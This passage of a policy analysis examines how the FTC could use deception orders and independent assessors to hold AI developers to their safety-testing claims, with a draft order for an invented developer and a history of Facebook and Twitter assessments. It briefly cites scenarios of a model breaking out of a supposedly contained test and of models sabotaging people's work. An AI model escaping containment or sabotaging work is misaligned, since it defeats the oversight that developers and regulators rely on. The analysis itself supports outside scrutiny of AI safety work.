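| A model that broke out of a test the developer had called contained | About 70% |
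| Users' data exposed in breach of a privacy promise | About 90% |

The last figure is high because it reflects the FTC's usual practice, but that assessor might look only at data security and never review records of bioweapons tests. Averaged over the cases the FTC is most likely to bring, there is perhaps a 60% chance of an assessor who examines some part of the developer's safety work.

The chance of getting that far is much lower. A reasonable guess is a 25% chance that the FTC charges OpenAI or Anthropic with deception over a safety claim by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that such a charge leads to an order. Multiplying the three figures (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6) gives 12%.

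None of these numbers comes from a large sample, and the true figure could easily be 5% or 25%. The first number is the least well supported, because the FTC hasn't said it is considering a deception charge and, with two commissioners voting, one change of mind could decide the matter. The estimate would rise after another serious incident and fall if a federal statute required audits, since the FTC would then have less reason to require them itself.

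### A draft order for Larkfield

Larkfield sold its August model for 17 days before finishing the tests it had promised. Suppose it settles, and the order takes effect on 1 March 2027. In outline, the order might read:

1. Larkfield must not misrepresent whether, when or how it tested a model, which version it tested, or what it found.
2. Before selling any newly trained model, Larkfield must finish every test on its published list, using the version it will sell. Otherwise it must state on the page where customers buy the model which tests are unfinished.
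3. Larkfield must keep a written testing program, with a named employee in charge, a dated log of each test, a signed approval for each launch and a yearly report to the board.
4. An assessor approved by the FTC must review the program after 180 days and then every two years for ten years. The assessor may rerun a sample of the tests.
5. Larkfield must tell business customers who signed between 4 and 21 August about the late tests, and let them cancel without charge.
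6. A senior executive must certify compliance every year, and Larkfield must report any launch that breaks item 2 within 14 days.
7. Larkfield must keep its test logs, launch approvals, safety claims and answers to customers' security questionnaires for five years.

Item 2 replaces "frontier" with "newly trained", so Larkfield can't avoid the requirement by calling its next model a minor update. It also lets the company disclose a missing test instead of delaying the launch. With that option, the order requires only the truth about testing, which makes it easier to defend under *Jacob Siegel*. The order is also specific enough for a judge to enforce, as *LabMD* requires.

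Larkfield could, however, shorten its list of tests or launch an untested model with a prominent warning and still comply with the order. An order based on deception authority can more easily get a developer to describe its tests honestly than ensure that the tests are good.

Larkfield would have a better chance of negotiating away Item 4 than any other item, since its late tests injured nobody. It might offer an annual sworn certification instead.

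### What breaking the order could cost

On 1 June 2028 Larkfield launches another model, and its sales page states that all the tests are complete. They actually finish on 1 July, so the claim is false for 30 days. During that time Larkfield sends the page to 400 business customers, and 100,000 people visit it. The maximum penalty at the current rate depends on what counts as a violation:

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
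|---|---|---|
| One false statement | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day it stayed up | 30 | $1,592,640 |
| Each business customer who received it | 400 | $21,235,200 |
| Each visitor to the page | 100,000 | $5,308,800,000 |

If Larkfield also reported the launch to the FTC on 15 September instead of by 15 June, the 92-day delay could add $4,884,096. The maximum for both failures, counted by the day, would be $6,476,736.

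A court can set any amount up to the maximum, but courts rarely impose the largest possible totals. In the leading case, from 1981, Reader's Digest had broken an FTC order by mailing about 18 million imitation checks and similar items. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed that each item was a separate violation but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, roughly ten cents per item. Courts consider the company's good or bad faith, the harm to the public, what the company gained, its ability to pay and the need to uphold the authority of FTC orders. For Larkfield, a penalty in the low millions seems more realistic than one in the billions, unless emails showed that its executives knew the claim was false.

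Larkfield would probably also remain under the order for longer. Illuminate's order lasts ten years from the date of issue or from the latest federal complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. Under the same clause, a complaint filed in March 2029 would extend Larkfield's order from 2037 to 2039, unless the court found that Larkfield had not violated the order.

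## How well independent assessments under FTC orders have worked

If the FTC put an AI developer under independent assessment, the assessor's reports would give the agency regular outside evidence of whether the company was testing its models as promised. The record of assessors under privacy and security orders is the best guide to how useful those reports would be. Facebook has had two assessors since 2012. The first approved the company's privacy controls for a period in which executives learned of large-scale misuse of user data. The second assessor's first report identified serious weaknesses.

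### Facebook and PricewaterhouseCoopers

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess the privacy program that its 2012 FTC order required. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that PwC spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 in-person meetings for the first report. Ortutay (2013) reported for the Associated Press that PwC found the program met or exceeded the order's requirements.

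By the second report, Facebook had defined its program through nine "assertions" about what it achieved and 61 controls, meaning procedures such as staff training and security checks, that supported them. PwC tested those controls rather than working from a list of risks drawn up by the FTC. After FTC staff asked how the report dealt with companies Facebook had bought, Facebook (2015) forwarded a letter in which PwC explained that it had left out those still operating independently. Staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017, so they were evidently reading the reports.

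Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an outside developer's app. EPIC, a privacy group that sued to obtain the assessments, dates the collection to 2014 through 2016, a span that falls within two of PwC's reporting periods. Facebook executives knew about the collection by December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded that the company's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017.

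CBS News pointed out that the public version of the report doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leak. Either PwC was relying on a client that withheld the most important fact of the period, or it knew about the leak and decided that it didn't change its conclusion. In PwC's defense, by mid-2015 Facebook had closed the route through which most apps collected data about users' friends, so the controls PwC tested may have been better than the ones that had failed.

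PwC's 2013 assessment had also identified a related weakness. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to user data followed Facebook's rules, the New York Times reported in November 2018. The public version of the assessment omitted this finding. The FTC had the full assessment, but the government did not sue Facebook for violating the order until 2019.

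PwC's last assessment, for the two years to February 2019, was much harsher. PwC said it could not complete the work, but would have found the controls insufficiently effective if it had. *The Hill* obtained the assessment, and its article *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* lists faults in how Facebook authorized outside developers and handled privacy incidents. By then the FTC had been publicly investigating those subjects for more than a year, so PwC was confirming a known problem.

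### The second assessor, and a fault that led to corrections

Under the 2020 order, which accompanied the $5 billion penalty, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives had to certify compliance to the FTC, and a new board committee of independent directors would hear directly from the assessor, according to Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020). The company chose the consulting firm Protiviti as assessor, and FTC staff and the Justice Department approved it.

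Protiviti's first report ran to more than 230 pages and covered only six months. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reported that Protiviti did not rely on managers' assertions and based its evaluation on principles from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Protiviti found the foundations of an effective program in place but wrote that "substantial additional work is required".

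This is the best-documented example of an FTC-ordered assessment leading to corrections. In the letter it sent with the report, Facebook (2021) wrote that Protiviti's feedback had "in multiple instances, led to immediate enhancements" before the report was finished. Two years later the company, now called Meta, had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its systems to protect data better, according to its *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023). In a later filing, Meta (2024) maintained that it had addressed every 2021 finding and that the 2023 assessment supported the program's design.

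All of this evidence about the corrections comes from the company, and the public versions leave out most of the details. Even so, the corrections seem to go beyond what PwC's early reports achieved. The comparison doesn't show why, because the assessor, the order and the company's motivation all changed at once, and a company that has just paid $5 billion may cooperate with any assessor.

The FTC drew a less favorable conclusion from the same report. In May 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* cited Protiviti's findings as evidence that Meta had failed to establish an effective program. It noted that the problems with outside developers involved "the same areas" that had led to the earlier case. Among other new restrictions, the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the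 privacy program had no material gaps.

Meta answered that a report on the first six months of a 20-year order was meant as a beginning. In *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, the law firm Kelley Drye objected that the proposal would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". Meta also challenged the FTC's power to reopen the settlement, and an appeals court revived that challenge in May 2025, according to MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The government was still opposing it in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

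A candid assessment had therefore helped Meta fix its program but also given the FTC grounds to seek tougher terms. An AI developer that saw this might try to hire the least critical assessor the FTC would accept. The FTC can't realistically promise to ignore an assessor's findings, but it could treat faults more leniently when the company fixes them promptly.

A company's statements about outside reviews can also become evidence against it. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 a jury found Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the scandal. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge then imposed a $25 billion penalty, five times what Facebook had paid in the FTC case. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer,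 advertised its assessor's approval as broader than the report justified, the FTC could test that as a new claim.

### Twitter and Ernst & Young

The FTC's 2011 order against Twitter followed break-ins by hackers and required an outside assessment of the company's security program every other year for ten years, according to Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*. From 2013 to 2019, while that requirement was in force, Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising, which later cost it $150 million. The public learned of this when Twitter announced it in October 2019. An assessor checking the company's defenses against hackers may have had no reason to ask where the advertising team got its data.

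Two months after the 2022 settlement, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. At a Senate hearing that September, Zatko said many of the checks had consisted of interviews, so Twitter was in effect assessing itself. Twitter, which had fired him in January, called his account inaccurate.

The next dispute was over whether the FTC had put pressure on an assessor. Ernst & Young was preparing the first assessment under the 2022 order when Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X Corp., that October. In testimony quoted by the House Judiciary Committee (2023), Ernst & Young partner David Roque described the FTC as "very adamant" that the firm would produce a report. Fortune (2023) reported that X asked a federal court to end the order, complaining that the investigation had "spiraled out of control"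 and that it had received 16 demand letters since Musk's takeover. X also accused the FTC of pressing the firm to find faults, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Seeks Access to Auditor's Contact With Privacy Regulator* (2023).

Lexology reported that the Justice Department called the claims of bias and interference false, and the court denied X's request in November 2023. The FTC can insist that an assessor finish its report without telling it what to find. Roque's testimony showed both pressure from the FTC and chaos inside Twitter, according to *Twitter's pitched regulatory battle with US FTC revealed in deposition by auditor* (Swift, 2023). The FTC could have avoided some of the suspicion by putting its expectations in writing and sending the company a copy.

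Employees seem to have done more than any assessor to enforce the 2022 order. According to the advocacy group Check My Ads, the FTC told Congress in 2024 that Musk, the company's new owner, had directed staff to take actions that would have violated the order. Longtime security employees stepped in and added safeguards. The order probably helped them, because they could tell Musk that following his instructions would be illegal. An order covering AI tests might similarly help a safety team that wants to delay a launch.

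X is also trying to end the order, whose obligations would otherwise last until 2042. In a 2026 petition to the FTC, X Corp. argues that compliance takes engineers away from innovation at a group of companies that includes the AI developer xAI, and that ending the order would help American leadership in AI. According to the FTC (2026), X also argues that the people responsible for the old failures have left and that it has since built a "world-class" privacy program. Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that by this reasoning any company could escape oversight by changing its name. An AI developer under an order could make X's argument about innovation even more directly, and the Rytr decision suggests that the present commissioners would be receptive.

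### What Gray and Hoofnagle found in the reports

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, studied the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments as a fellow at Stanford and called them "woefully inadequate" in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). Both companies had chosen a type of review called an attestation, in which managers state what their program does and the assessor looks for evidence that supports the statement. At worst this is circular, because the assessor certifies that a program is reasonable based on managers' assertion that it is.

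Google's assessor checked seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. A company could satisfy most of these while misusing people's data. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump over a bar that the athlete designed.

The accounting profession had published detailed privacy principles with examples of suitable controls, but Google and Facebook used less demanding, customized checklists instead. The orders allowed this because they required only procedures "generally accepted in the profession", and the profession recommended its principles without requiring them. AI developers could also use their own checklists if an order mentions accepted standards without naming one.

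Gray's most relevant finding for AI is that the assessments did not appear to list the promises companies had made to the public outside their official privacy policies, or to check whether the companies had kept them. The first Google assessment also covered the period of the company's Safari tracking, but the public version does not mention the tracking. An assessor of Larkfield might likewise review its safety framework without reading the sales page that the hospital relied on.

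Gray worked from heavily redacted documents and described the paper as a work in progress, so some of the missing analysis may be behind the redactions. But Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had reached similar conclusions two years earlier. Hoofnagle's article, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, starts from the premise that fines are too small to matter to the largest companies, so regulators depend on monitoring. Hoofnagle also obtained the 2014 assessment of TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, through a freedom-of-information request and argued that it showed the weaknesses of the assessment model.

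Both critics stress that an assessment is not an audit. An auditor measures a company against criteria set in advance, whereas an assessor may only certify that the company meets a standard the company wrote itself. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, PwC appeared to concede this difference to *The New York Times*. FTC officials had encouraged people to confuse the two. When the Google and Facebook orders were new, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure the companies were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies.

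The FTC's most useful response was to rewrite its orders. In January 2020 it announced stricter evidence requirements for assessors, like those now in Illuminate's order. These changes directly address assessors' reliance on managers' statements, but they do less to address who writes the standard.

### Payment, secrecy and weak follow-up

Critics often blame weak assessments on companies paying their own assessors. PwC's 2015 letter supports this view, because the FTC had asked what PwC tested and PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client". Gray suggested that the FTC could hire and direct the assessor at the company's expense. That would probably help, but payment can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook also chose Protiviti, which still wrote a critical report.

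Secrecy mainly makes it harder for the public to judge an assessment. The public version omits the specific weaknesses Protiviti found, and Swift attributes this partly to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that gave companies more say over what counts as confidential. Without the details, customers can't tell whether a fault affected them, and other experts can't criticize the assessor's methods. However, the FTC had the full reports all along, so secrecy doesn't explain why it was slow to act on them.

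The FTC's follow-up on Facebook's early assessments was weak. It accepted them for years, although it could have demanded the underlying documents or rejected a report as too narrow. It did reject the assessments of Upromise, a college-savings company, which paid $500,000 in 2017 partly because they were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The resulting order required Upromise to get the FTC's approval for the scope and design of the next assessment, as well as for the assessor. An order against an AI developer should probably include the same term.

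A favorable assessment can make enforcement harder. When the FTC settled with the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency shouldn't fault security practices an outside assessor had approved. Gray therefore wanted the FTC to state that getting an assessment doesn't protect a company from charges. If the FTC accepted a weak assessment of an AI developer, the developer might be better able to defend itself in a later case than if nobody had assessed it.

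Of the five causes, the company-written standard and the FTC's weak follow-up seem the most serious. A skeptical assessor can look for evidence beyond what managers say, but will have little to report if the company meets an easy standard, and the assessor's criticism achieves little if the FTC doesn't respond.

### Standards and assessors for an AI safety program

AI auditing has at least one formal standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and describes how an organization should manage the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified under this standard. A 2025 companion standard sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates. But a certified company chooses many of its own controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An assessor that relied on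 it alone would risk repeating PwC's mistake.

In January 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale of assurance levels for audits of frontier AI developers, to show how much confidence each audit supports. The scale could stop a company from presenting a week of limited testing as a thorough inspection, but it isn't yet an accepted professional standard.

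The assessor would need two kinds of expertise. Ordinary auditors can check dates and records, but judging the tests takes specialists who can elicit dangerous capabilities from a model and recognize when a test has missed them. Some of these specialists depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. A security auditor and a specialist evaluator could share the job, as long as the report stated which of them supported each conclusion.

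Recent outside reviews suggest that the technical work is feasible:

- Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model, read its reasoning and received answers from OpenAI about how it had trained it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.
- In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.
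- In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can also reconstruct an incident. In all these cases the developer cooperated voluntarily and had some control over what the reviewers saw. An FTC assessor could insist on test logs, internal warnings and the exact model version that customers received. It wouldn't need a copy of the model's weights for most of this. It could run its tests on the developer's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft.

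### A framework that changes and a model that won't wait

A developer can rewrite its safety framework between assessments, just as a company under a security order can rewrite its own policies. But the framework may be the only document that lists the dangers the developer tests for. If Larkfield removed its hardest test in May and the assessor arrived in August, the assessor might find that Larkfield had fully complied with the rest of the framework.

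The simplest remedy is to assess each launch against the version in force on the launch date. The assessor could also compare successive versions and report every test the company had removed, when it did so and why. Some removals would be sensible, because tests become obsolete as models improve. An order based on deception might not stop the other removals, but the FTC would know about them and could check whether Larkfield had told its customers.

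The two-year cycle is a bigger problem. Under Larkfield's draft order, the first 180 days end on 28 August 2027, and the next assessment covers the two years to 28 August 2029. The false claim on Larkfield's sales page of 1 June 2028 would come almost 15 months before that period ends. By then the claim would have been gone for more than a year, and Larkfield would probably have replaced the model. The order's 14-day reporting rule is faster, but it depends on Larkfield reporting itself.

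A short check at every launch would work better. The assessor would confirm that each listed test ended before the sale date and that the tested version matched the one on sale. That should take days at most if the records are in order. It would give the assessor much less power than the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta, because the launch wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the whole program. The full assessment every two years could then focus on whether the tests were any good.

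With that arrangement, the assessor would have caught the June 2028 launch on the first day, because the log would have shown tests still running. The assessor would be less likely to catch a test that finished on time but measured the wrong things.
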